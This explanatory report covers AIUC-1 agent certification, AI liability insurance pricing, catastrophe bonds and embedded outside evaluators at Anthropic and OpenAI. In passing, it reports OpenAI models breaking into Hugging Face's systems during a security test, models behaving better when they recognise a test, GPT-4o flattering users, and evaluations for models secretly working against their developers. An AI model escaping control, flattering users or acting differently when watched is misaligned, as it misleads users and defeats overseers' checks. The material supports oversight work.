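| Reliability | 4 | Prevent made-up answers |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent did |
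| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Companies meet these requirements through 130 more specific controls. Half are mandatory and half optional, and which ones apply depends on what the agent can do. An agent that issues refunds, for example, needs limits on their number or size. But human approval for sensitive actions and a way for users to pause or stop the agent are both optional.

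Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. First, the company and AIUC agree on which agent to assess. They then look for gaps in its safeguards, and the company fixes them. Next, AIUC attacks the live system with thousands of simulated cases modelled on real AI failures. Finally, the auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC reviews it and issues a certificate that lasts 12 months.

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser warns buyers to read the certificate's scope carefully. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he notes that the standard doesn't define an "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit. A company could certify its simplest agent and sell a riskier one under the same brand.

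The standard also sets no numerical pass mark for the tests. If an agent invents a refund rule in 20 of 1,000 simulated conversations, the published requirements don't specify whether that 2 percent failure rate is good enough. Limebear says the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk, so a customer can judge the results from the full report but not from the badge alone.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor repeats the audit every year. AIUC can also revise the standard every quarter, far more often than the electrical code is revised. A company might still replace the model inside its agent the week after a test. AIUC-1 requires a named manager to approve such a change, but the next scheduled outside test could be almost three months away. In its filing, AIUC advises banks to reassess the affected safeguards whenever the model changes.

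### What a company must show about made-up answers

The reliability requirements are meant to prevent failures like that of the Air Canada chatbot, which invented a refund rule. Three parts of AIUC-1 would apply to a similar agent today.

The company must first have safeguards against made-up answers. According to Prediction Guard, which sells software for this purpose, one control requires "code or configuration showing groundedness validation" as evidence. A groundedness check compares the agent's draft answer with a trusted source before the customer sees it. For the airline, the software would compare "you can claim the discount after your trip" with the bereavement policy, find that they conflict, and block the answer.

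Code alone doesn't prove that the check works, so AIUC-1 also requires outside experts to test for made-up answers at least every three months. Their report must cover the risks tested, the method and the findings, and must track what the company did about each problem and by when, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. The company also needs a plan for made-up answers that cost customers a lot of money, covering who is responsible, how the company will tell customers and how it will limit the damage.

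AIUC-1 is much more specific than the two general frameworks that companies often use. ISO 42001, an international standard, covers how a company manages AI, including its policies, leadership reviews and records. Accredited bodies certify companies for three years and check them each year. An airline could meet the standard by showing that it has a sound process for handling the risk of made-up answers, even if nobody outside the company had tested its chatbot with questions. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US federal standards agency, is voluntary guidance, and nobody issues certificates for it.

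One advantage of ISO 42001 is that outside bodies accredit the firms that certify against it, whereas AIUC accredits the auditors of its own standard. Zeltser suggests that buyers look for both certificates, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO 42001 covers the company that runs it. AIUC-1 has since gained some outside recognition. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security standards, added it to a public registry that companies use to compare suppliers.

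### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs makes software that generates speech. Its customers use it to build voice agents that answer support calls, book appointments and sell things. On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1.

To earn the certificate, ElevenLabs's agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. The company says the results confirmed that the agents were robust, but its announcement doesn't give the number of failures. Even if an agent passed all 417 tests in one category, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.7 percent, or about 700 failures in 100,000 calls, at 95 percent confidence and assuming the tests resembled ordinary calls. The real rate is probably lower, because AIUC makes its tests harder than ordinary calls, but the tests can't include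 attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The policy covers financial losses from made-up answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something false. The policy also covers what agents do after ElevenLabs' customers deploy them, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

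The announcement omits most of what an outsider would need to judge the policy, including the insurer, limit, premium and exclusions. AIUC has said its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. If ElevenLabs bought that much coverage and one faulty update affected all three million voice agents on its platform, the policy would pay about $17 per agent.

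It is also unclear whether the policy covers every customer's agent or only the certified ones. A customer's agent doesn't inherit ElevenLabs' certificate. ElevenLabs says that an agent on its platform starts up to 75 percent of the way to certification, and that the Italian property site Immobiliare.it needed four more weeks to certify its own. The policy therefore either covers many agents that AIUC has never tested or covers far fewer than three million.

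AIUC itself told the FSB that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a bank has configured its own agent properly. An agent that ElevenLabs tested thoroughly may still give wrong answers if a customer connects it to an out-of-date price list.

### Other policies on the market

AIUC was not the first to sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched an AI liability policy in April 2025, three months before AIUC's launch, according to InsureYourAgent (2026). The main policies with reported limits are:

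| Seller | Main customers | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Companies with certified AI agents | $50 million |
| Armilla | Businesses that use or sell AI | $25 million per organisation |
| Testudo | Businesses exposed to AI claims | $9.25 million |
| HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re | Small and medium-sized businesses | Ordinary small-business limits |

Armilla AI (2026) announced its $25 million limit in January 2026. The figures for Testudo and HSB are less certain because they come from *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026) by AgentInsured, an anonymous website. The map counted at least twelve insurers or programmes with meaningful AI limits by April 2026. Klaimee, a newer start-up, sells errors and omissions cover for AI agents.

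These are small amounts by the standards of commercial insurance. The largest is a sixth of the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had for new AI risks in 2025. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, but only if insurers first build shared databases, standards and models. In 2025, Kvist predicted a $500 billion market by 2030, which would be about 30 times the size of today's cyber insurance market.

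### Would a bad certificate cost AIUC money?

The most serious criticism of AIUC is that it earns money at several stages of its own scheme. Zeltser points out that the company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zack Korman, another critic he cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could lose a customer by being strict, as a credit rating agency could. Underwriters Laboratories also had several of these roles, but the insurers who relied on its mark were separate companies.

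Roles overlap similarly among the applicants. ElevenLabs holds the certificate and helps AIUC write the requirements for voice agents. Companies with technical knowledge often help write industry standards, and AIUC could hardly write good ones without them. But these companies have little reason to suggest a requirement that their own products would fail.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business keeps them honest, because certifying an unsafe agent will lead to claims that hurt AIUC. The strength of this reply depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays.

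AIUC itself probably pays little of the losses. Traditional insurers back the policies, and AIUC has not published what share of the losses it keeps, if any. Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe the company as a supplier of standards, audits and risk models to insurers. Armilla works in a comparable way. In *Armilla AI*, Lloyd's lists that company as a managing general agent, a firm that sells and often prices policies for insurers. Such a firm usually earns commission, and the insurers pay the claims.

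AIUC's share of the losses determines whether it gains by certifying an unsafe agent. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC arranges a $10 million policy for an agent that seems to have a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a full claim. Ignoring expenses, the insurers charge $100,000 a year. If the true chance is 3 in 100, whoever carries the risk will lose an average of $200,000 a year. AIUC earns $60,000 a year from the customer in fees and commission. If it bears 5 percent of the loss, the agent costs it $10,000 a year, leaving it $50,000 ahead. AIUC would do better to turn the customer away only if it bore more than 30 percent of the loss.

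AIUC would struggle to carry that much risk on its largest policies. It had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026). Even if that came on top of the original $15 million, one full claim on a $50 million policy would use up nearly all of the $55 million total.

The founders have a better argument than their direct share of the losses, which is that insurers that lose money on certified agents can stop backing AIUC's policies, and AIUC would then lose that whole line of business. The insurers see every claim and can usually reconsider when policies come up for renewal. Investors who relied on credit ratings before 2008 found it harder to respond, because many held bonds that ran for decades and discovered the problem all at once.

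This pressure should work well for common failures, such as wrong refund promises, which would show up in claims within a year or two. It works less well for rare, very large losses, because AIUC could certify careless companies for a decade without such a claim, and insurers would have no reason to complain until after a loss had occurred.

Insurers also can't penalize AIUC for a bad certificate if nobody insured the agent. A company can get certified to satisfy its customers and never buy the policy, in which case AIUC collects a fee and risks only its reputation. ElevenLabs describes itself as the first voice company to earn the certificate but the first company of any kind to get the insurance, which suggests that other companies already had the certificate without the insurance.

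AIUC acknowledged part of the problem when it told the FSB that it has a commercial interest in outside checks and warned that relying on a few testing companies could create "correlated false confidence". It could answer much of the criticism by publishing its share of the losses and the claims record of certified agents. The insurers could help by paying a different company to repeat some of the tests.

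### What the certificate does not cover

AIUC-1 applies to products, such as customer service agents, that companies build on frontier models and sell to businesses or use in them. It doesn't certify how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a model or uses it internally before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were not running in such a product, so certifying a product that used the same models would not have warned anyone of the break-in.

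The limit shows most clearly in the two requirements on harm to society, one on help with cyberattacks and the other on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results, so the certificate adds no independent check of the developer on these dangers. It is reasonable for a company that builds a booking agent to pass on the developer's results, because it can't realistically test whether the underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen.

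The insurance is likely to have a similar gap. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues consider the failure of a model provider uninsurable for now, because so many businesses rely on the same few models, and they advise insurers to exclude it. A business with such a policy would be covered if its own agent misquoted a price, but might not be if a defect in the underlying model made every agent misquote prices at once.

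## Pricing AI risk when nobody has to buy cover

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but they have few AI claims to work from. Losses still lag behind the spread of the technology, according to Allianz's *AI Risk*. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, found no history of settled claims for AI agents. An insurer might charge a very high price to be safe, but that works badly in a voluntary market because customers who think the price is too high can go without cover.

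### A formula for AI agents

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for the yearly premium:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − margin)

The last column of this table gives invented figures for a customer service agent:

| Input | What it measures | Where the insurer gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost of an average claim | Past AI incidents and similar losses without AI | $20,000 |
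| Probability | Chance of a claim per interaction | Tests now, claims records later | 1 in 1 million |
| Exposure | How much the customer uses the agent | Usage records, or revenue as a rough substitute | 10 million interactions |
| System factor | The agent's design and safeguards | Technical review | 0.8 |
| Sector factor | The danger of errors in that industry | Losses in the industry | 1.5 |
| Accumulation factor | The chance that many customers claim at once | Catastrophe models, few of which exist for AI | 1.25 |
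| Margin | Costs and profit, as a share of the premium | The insurer's own accounts | 25% |

The first three figures imply ten claims a year, costing $200,000 in total. The system factor lowers this to $160,000 because the agent has good safeguards, and the sector factor raises it to $240,000. The accumulation factor adds $60,000, bringing the cost to $300,000. Dividing by 0.75 gives a premium of $400,000, of which the insurer keeps $100,000 for its costs and profit.

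Severity, the size of a loss when one occurs, is the easiest input to borrow from older kinds of insurance. A chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted article exposes its owner to much the same lawsuit as an employee who copies one. Public databases of AI incidents help less, because they rarely record what an incident cost. The largest losses seem to be growing. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline C$812. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

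Insurers usually measure exposure by revenue or number of employees. Neither reflects AI use well, since one firm may run an agent once a week while another of the same size runs one thousands of times an hour. Trout and colleagues would rather insurers get usage records from the model provider, much as some car insurers track how a customer drives. Use often jumps when a company moves from a trial to full operation. If the agent in the example handled 30 million interactions instead of 10 million, expected claims would triple, but a fixed premium would stay at $400,000.

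The system factor lets an insurer reward safeguards whose exact effect it can't measure. For example, some defences against prompt injection only look for suspicious text, and an inventive attacker can get past them. Others, such as CaMeL, give a much firmer guarantee by keeping the user's instructions separate from the material the agent reads. The insurer should not count the same safeguard twice, though. If it tested the agent with its safeguards switched on, the probability already reflects them, and the system factor of 0.8 is an undeserved discount. Without that discount, the premium would be $500,000.

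A mistake in the probability matters most, because the probability is the hardest input to estimate. Suppose the true chance of a claim is 1 in 100,000, ten times the insurer's estimate. Expected claims are then $2.4 million a year. The insurer charged $400,000 when it should have charged $4 million, so it loses $2 million before paying its own costs.

If the true chance is 1 in 10 million, the right premium is $40,000, and a customer with some idea of its own risk will turn down cover priced at $400,000. Because of this adverse selection, the insurer can't count on its pricing errors to cancel out.

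### Tests in place of claims records

Trout and colleagues suggest using tests until insurers have enough claims data. In a performance evaluation, testers run the agent through realistic tasks and count its failures, which helps the insurer estimate the probability of a loss. In red teaming, they attack the agent to find out how much damage it could do, which helps the insurer estimate severity. Benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, allow quick comparisons between models but are too general to price one company's agent. For systems made of several agents, testers can corrupt one agent's output and see whether the error spreads to the others.

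Tests have an advantage over even a good claims record because they measure the current system. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, while use grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the two years, and an insurer still relying on the 2023 rate in 2025 would have charged about five times too much. The estimate is very rough because it combines news reports, lawsuits and developers' own content moderation figures.

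But test results can mislead an insurer, partly because serious failures may be too rare to show up. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in a million conversations would fail seriously, testers would need to run about 3 million realistic conversations without a serious failure. ElevenLabs's agents went through only 5,835 tests.

Most failures don't lead to a claim. Suppose an agent misquotes a price in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. Most customers will notice the mistake, lose nothing or not bother to complain. If 1 misquote in 1,000 leads to a claim, the chance of a claim per conversation is 1 in a million. If 1 in 100 does, the chance is 1 in 100,000, and an insurer that assumed 1 in a million has underestimated it tenfold. Testers can measure how often the agent misquotes a price, but only experience with real customers shows how often a misquote leads to a claim. Red teaming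 results are even harder to turn into a probability, because nobody knows how many people will attack the agent next year.

If insurers reward high test scores, developers would have a reason to train their models for the test, which could make it less useful. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, is concerned that chasing scores on narrow benchmarks can make models more alike. Insurers would then find it harder to tell good systems from bad ones, and more of their customers' systems might fail in the same way.

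Xu and colleagues propose pricing each job an AI agent does using a log of its actions and information about what the customer could lose. The same action, such as deleting a file, may be harmless in a test environment but ruinous at a bank. In a simulated portfolio, charging every customer of the same product a flat price produced an average pricing error of $17,700 per job, which their method reduced to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000.

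The method did so well in the simulation partly because the researchers' own rules determined the losses. On 5,000 real logs from coding agents, their risk score ranked a dangerous run above a safe one only about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 simulated loss estimates they checked, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than real claims would be.

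In the same paper, accurate prices did not reduce losses by themselves, but the researchers also used the logs to decide when a person should review an action before the agent took it. On 1,000 real coding logs, such controls cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. An insurer that can read an agent's logs may therefore do more good by helping to prevent harmful actions than by pricing their risk.

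### Why cover for a frontier developer costs so much

An AI customer service agent causes small, fairly frequent claims, so its premium depends mainly on the expected loss. Cover for a catastrophe at a frontier developer is priced differently. The figures below are illustrative, not market prices.

Suppose an insurer sells a developer $1 billion of cover, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount. The expected payout is $1 million a year. But the claim could come in the first year, when the insurer has collected only $1 million in premiums. If it has no other business, it has to hold the full $1 billion in reserve from the start.

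The investors who provide the $1 billion reserve could lose all of it. If they want 8 percent a year on top of what the reserve earns in safe assets, that costs the insurer $80 million a year. Expected claims add $1 million, so the insurer must charge $81 million a year before its own expenses, and only about 1 percent of that price pays for expected claims.

Safer conduct then barely changes the price. If the developer halves the chance of an accident, the expected payout falls by $500,000 and the premium falls by 0.6 percent, from $81 million to $80.5 million. If the accident would cause $100 billion of harm in total, the same improvement is worth $50 million a year to society. A developer that considered only its premium would not spend even $1 million on it.

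The insurer has little reason to study the developer closely either. If the true chance were 1 in 100, ten times its estimate, the right price would be $90 million, only 11 percent more than it charged. The same tenfold underestimate would have ruined the insurer of the customer service agent. Investors might demand more than 8 percent from a developer they considered reckless, so a good safety record could still save the developer money.

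The result is close to what insurers have suggested. From conversations with them, Trout expects a frontier developer to pay about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, and errors and omissions cover for technology companies costs 0.3 to 3 percent. The match doesn't prove that the cost of capital is 8 percent, because insurers may also fear that an accident is far more likely than 1 in 1,000.

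Other parts of an insurer's price also have nothing to do with the customer's behaviour. In the simulated market of *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), premiums rise after recent claims, when panic spreads, or when the insurer's own finances weaken. A careful developer's premium could rise because a competitor had an accident.

### What pooling unrelated risks changes

Most insurers don't keep enough money to pay every policy in full at once. Solvency rules in Europe and the United States typically require enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. That capital can be much less than the sum of the policy limits if the policies cover unrelated risks.

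Suppose a large reinsurer covers the AI developer and 19 unrelated disasters, such as an earthquake in Japan and a hurricane in Florida. Each policy has a $1 billion limit and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a full payout. With a single reserve of $1 billion, the reinsurer could pay every claim unless two of the disasters happened in the same year, which should occur about once in 5,300 years. The 20 customers can therefore share the $80 million cost of the reserve:

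| | Developer insured alone | Developer pooled with 19 unrelated risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payout | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the reserve | $80 million | $4 million |
| Price before expenses | $81 million | $5 million |
| Saving from halving the chance of an accident | 0.6% | 10% |

Pooling makes the cover far cheaper and gives the developer a stronger reason to become safer, although doing so still saves it only $500,000. It also gives the insurer a reason to care about the probability again, because underestimating it tenfold would now mean charging $5 million for a policy that should cost $14 million.

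This depends on the risks being unrelated. Twenty AI developers would be a much worse pool if they used similar training methods and safeguards. In the extreme case, if one newly discovered attack worked against all of them, the insurer would need $20 billion, and each developer would again have to pay for a $1 billion reserve.

### When one failure affects thousands of customers

Insurers of AI agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. In Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*, Michael von Gablenz of the reinsurer Munich Re said that even the best model will sometimes be wrong. An insurer can plan for a steady number of such errors, but it is much harder to plan for one error that affects every customer at once.

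Property insurers limit this accumulation risk by covering buildings in different places and industries. Armilla and the reinsurance broker Lockton Re pointed out, in a report covered by Asia Insurance Review, that this doesn't help if a hospital, a bank and a shop all use the same AI system. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, adds that such losses could spread quickly across countries and that insurers have trouble modelling them with existing methods.

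There have already been small examples of failures in shared AI systems. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after finding that the model flattered users and reinforced some people's delusions. Security researchers also found a flaw that could have exposed customer records through any agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Agents also share cloud providers, and three companies supply about 60 percent of the cloud computing they run on. An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business.

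A shared failure can have a legal cause. One court ruling that made companies liable for more of what their agents do could increase claims on thousands of policies. Agents from different companies might also trigger harmful reactions in each other, as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes.

Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is still low or manageable. Most agents do narrow jobs, many developers keep a second provider's model as a backup, and companies usually fix flaws quickly. But they expect the risk to grow fast as businesses give agents more important work.

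Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the one using the customer service agent in the first example. In an ordinary year it pays $240 million in claims and has $300 million available for them after taking its margin. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 percent chance that a faulty model update makes failures ten times as common at every company. Claims that year would reach $2.4 billion, leaving the insurer $2.1 billion short.

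At 8 percent, holding that much in reserve costs $168 million a year, or $168,000 per customer. The possible bad year also raises expected claims by about $22,000 per customer. The accumulation factor of 1.25 brought in only $60,000 per customer. To cover both amounts, the factor would have to be about 1.8, which would raise the premium from $400,000 to about $573,000.

Xu and colleagues show that selling more policies wouldn't eliminate the insurer's risk from a shared failure. Let q be the chance of a shared failure, S the average claim cost per customer in a year with one, and I the average in a year without one. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average cost approaches q(1 − q)(S − I)² instead of zero. In this example, the standard deviation never falls below about $215,000 per customer, almost as much as the $240,000 the insurer expects to pay in an ordinary year.

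### How insurers limit the damage

Insurers rely mostly on exclusions and low limits, usually in the tens of millions of dollars. If each policy in the example had a yearly limit of $1 million, the insurer would pay at most $1 billion in the bad year and need a reserve of $700 million. Holding that reserve would cost $56,000 per customer, close to what the accumulation factor already brings in. Each customer would pay the other $1.4 million of its losses itself.

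An insurer can exclude losses caused by a defect in the underlying model, but it then has to prove where an error came from. If an AI agent invents a refund rule, the cause might be the model, the instructions the company gave it or an outdated document it consulted. To find out, an investigator may have to run the same question through the model without the company's software and then check the agent's records. If nobody kept those records, the insurer and the customer will probably dispute the cause.

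Higher charges let an insurer keep offering the cover, but customers may refuse to pay them. The insurer could make the charge fairer by varying it with each customer's exposure. A company that can switch to another provider's model within an hour is less exposed to a bad update than one that can't, so it should get a lower accumulation factor. This discount would reward a safeguard that the insurer can check fairly easily.

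Gallagher Re advises reinsurers to limit the total they could owe across many policies, according to The Royal Gazette. These limits protect reinsurers, but ordinary insurers would have to keep more of the risk or sell less cover. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that.

### Why companies buy insurance voluntarily

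Despite these costs, many companies want AI insurance. Trout and colleagues cite a Geneva Association survey in which more than 90 percent of business leaders said they needed cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. But a 10 percent increase can be small compared with the price of AI cover. A company that spends $100,000 a year on insurance would pay an extra $10,000, a fortieth of the premium in the first example.

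Contracts require some companies to buy cover. A business customer may refuse to use a supplier's AI agent unless the supplier can pay for the agent's mistakes. Banks also write insurance requirements into their loans. Other companies buy cover to protect their own assets, or to get an insurer's help preventing losses and handling claims.

Insurance may also let a company use an agent with less supervision. Xu and colleagues argue that automation makes sense when its benefit exceeds the combined cost of the premium, the controls and the remaining risk. Suppose an agent saves a company $1 million a year in staff time. If the premium is $400,000, monitoring costs $150,000 and the company expects $100,000 of uninsured losses, it gains $350,000. Without insurance, it might pay somebody to approve every action and lose most of the savings. Avoiding that expense is a good reason to buy a policy,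 but the agent could become more dangerous if the insurer's checks are weaker than the human review they replace.

None of these reasons leads a company to insure against harm that far exceeds its assets. Suppose an AI start-up with $200 million in assets could do $2 billion of harm to strangers. A customer might require it to carry $10 million of cover, enough to pay for the customer's own losses. A bank might require $50 million to protect its loan against ordinary lawsuits. The owners might choose $100 million to survive a fairly serious accident.

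The $2 billion accident would still bankrupt the company, and the victims would recover at most $300 million from the policy and the assets together. The owners have little reason to buy more cover, because the company is judgment-proof.

A rich developer, by contrast, could pay a $1 billion claim from its own funds, so it gains little from paying an insurer $81 million a year to take over an expected loss of $1 million. Trout expects the largest AI companies to insure themselves through captives (insurers they own) if the law lets them. He also doubts that insurers would offer a frontier developer much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover.

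### Could catastrophe bonds reveal a price?

Investors outside the insurance industry could provide some of the missing money. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds to hedge funds and other large investors, mostly to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which Weil co-wrote, proposes that frontier AI developers sell similar bonds.

The developer would set up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly fee called a coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, some or all of the money would go towards the damage. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond ended. Setting aside the full amount from the first day removes the risk that an insurer can't pay, but tying up the money still has a cost.

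The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year. They would want a coupon of 10 to 14 percent, enough to cover that loss and pay them four to six times as much again for taking the risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

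Under this pricing method, a developer that halved its expected loss would pay half the coupon. That is a much stronger incentive than in the $1 billion reserve example, but the proportional pricing may not hold for very unlikely events. At a 1-in-1,000 chance of a total loss, the method gives a coupon of only 0.5 to 0.7 percent. Few investors would risk $1 billion on a new and poorly understood danger for $5 million to $7 million a year. AI Frontiers acknowledges that investors have demanded higher multiples for such risks.

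Trading these bonds is also meant to reveal how dangerous investors think frontier AI is, but the coupon combines the expected loss with the investors' reward for taking the risk. A 12 percent coupon could mean an expected loss of 1 percent and a reward of 11 percent, 2 percent and 10 percent, or 3 percent and 9 percent. Investors may also want a higher reward because an AI catastrophe would probably send AI shares down, so they could lose money on the bond and their other investments at the same time.

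The price also depends on what triggers a payout. If a court must first order the developer to pay damages, the coupon reflects the chance that victims win their case as well as the chance of an accident, and payment could take years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment. But investors would be pricing that event, which might do little harm, and a disaster might not set off the trigger.

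AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought AI bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed, but market conditions could also be the cause. In the cyber market, for example, nobody had issued a catastrophe bond in 2026 by early September under Rule 144A, the American rule that issuers usually use to sell such bonds to large investors. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) attributes this to broader conditions in the insurance and reinsurance markets.

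Trout and colleagues add that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, and that investors would know much less about a model than its developer does. Somebody would still have to test the developer's systems and estimate the risk before the bonds were sold. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, independent evaluators would score each developer's safety, and a better score would mean a lower coupon. That could reward careful developers, but the discount would reflect the evaluators' opinion more than any new information from investors.

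The bonds would be more useful for comparing developers. If investors demanded 10 percent from one developer and 14 percent from another for bonds with the same trigger and length, they would probably consider the second developer riskier. A sudden rise in one developer's rate after an incident would also be informative if the other developers' rates stayed the same.

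## Outside checks on frontier developers, by agreement and by law

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, though no law required it, to let outside researchers work inside their companies and examine some of what product certificates like AIUC-1 leave out, such as how a developer trains its models. In Europe, developers that sign a voluntary code, which is backed by a binding law, promise outside testing. California and New York only require developers to disclose what outside testing they use.

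### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company's own staff may use a dangerous model long before the public does. The danger depends too on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

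Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that checks on finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo gets work from the kind of access it recommends, but the break-in supports its case, since OpenAI's models escaped during a security test.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the improvement of their models and give outside evaluators "employee-like access" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to match the commitment, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Elon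 Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitment.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information from their reports but can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that, to be independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has previously refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though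 it has used free computing credits from them.

On November 5, METR published two reports based on extensive private data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic used as an early warning about automated AI research. A developer with a veto might well have blocked that finding.

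Anthropic could still withhold evidence from the other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what evidence is missing, but they can't check its reasoning.

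Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year, when METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. The two exercises addressed different questions, so they are only loosely comparable. But evaluators with deeper access will probably see more commercially sensitive information, and so have more to leave out.

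*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify. Standards are harder to develop when evaluators publish only their judgments, because other researchers can't improve on their methods. An engineer could check UL's verdict on a light switch by buying the switch and repeating the test, but researchers can't check METR's verdicts this way.

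*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR has too few staff for the job, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The point about revocation is harder to answer than the one about social ties. METR has disclosed those ties, and also that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Its November disagreement with Anthropic shows that these ties don't prevent criticism, though nobody can tell whether they soften it.

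Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic also says pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the work, is much smaller and could come to depend on the contract. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

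### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations that will each examine a different part of its work:

| Assessor | What it examines | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
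| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, no payment |

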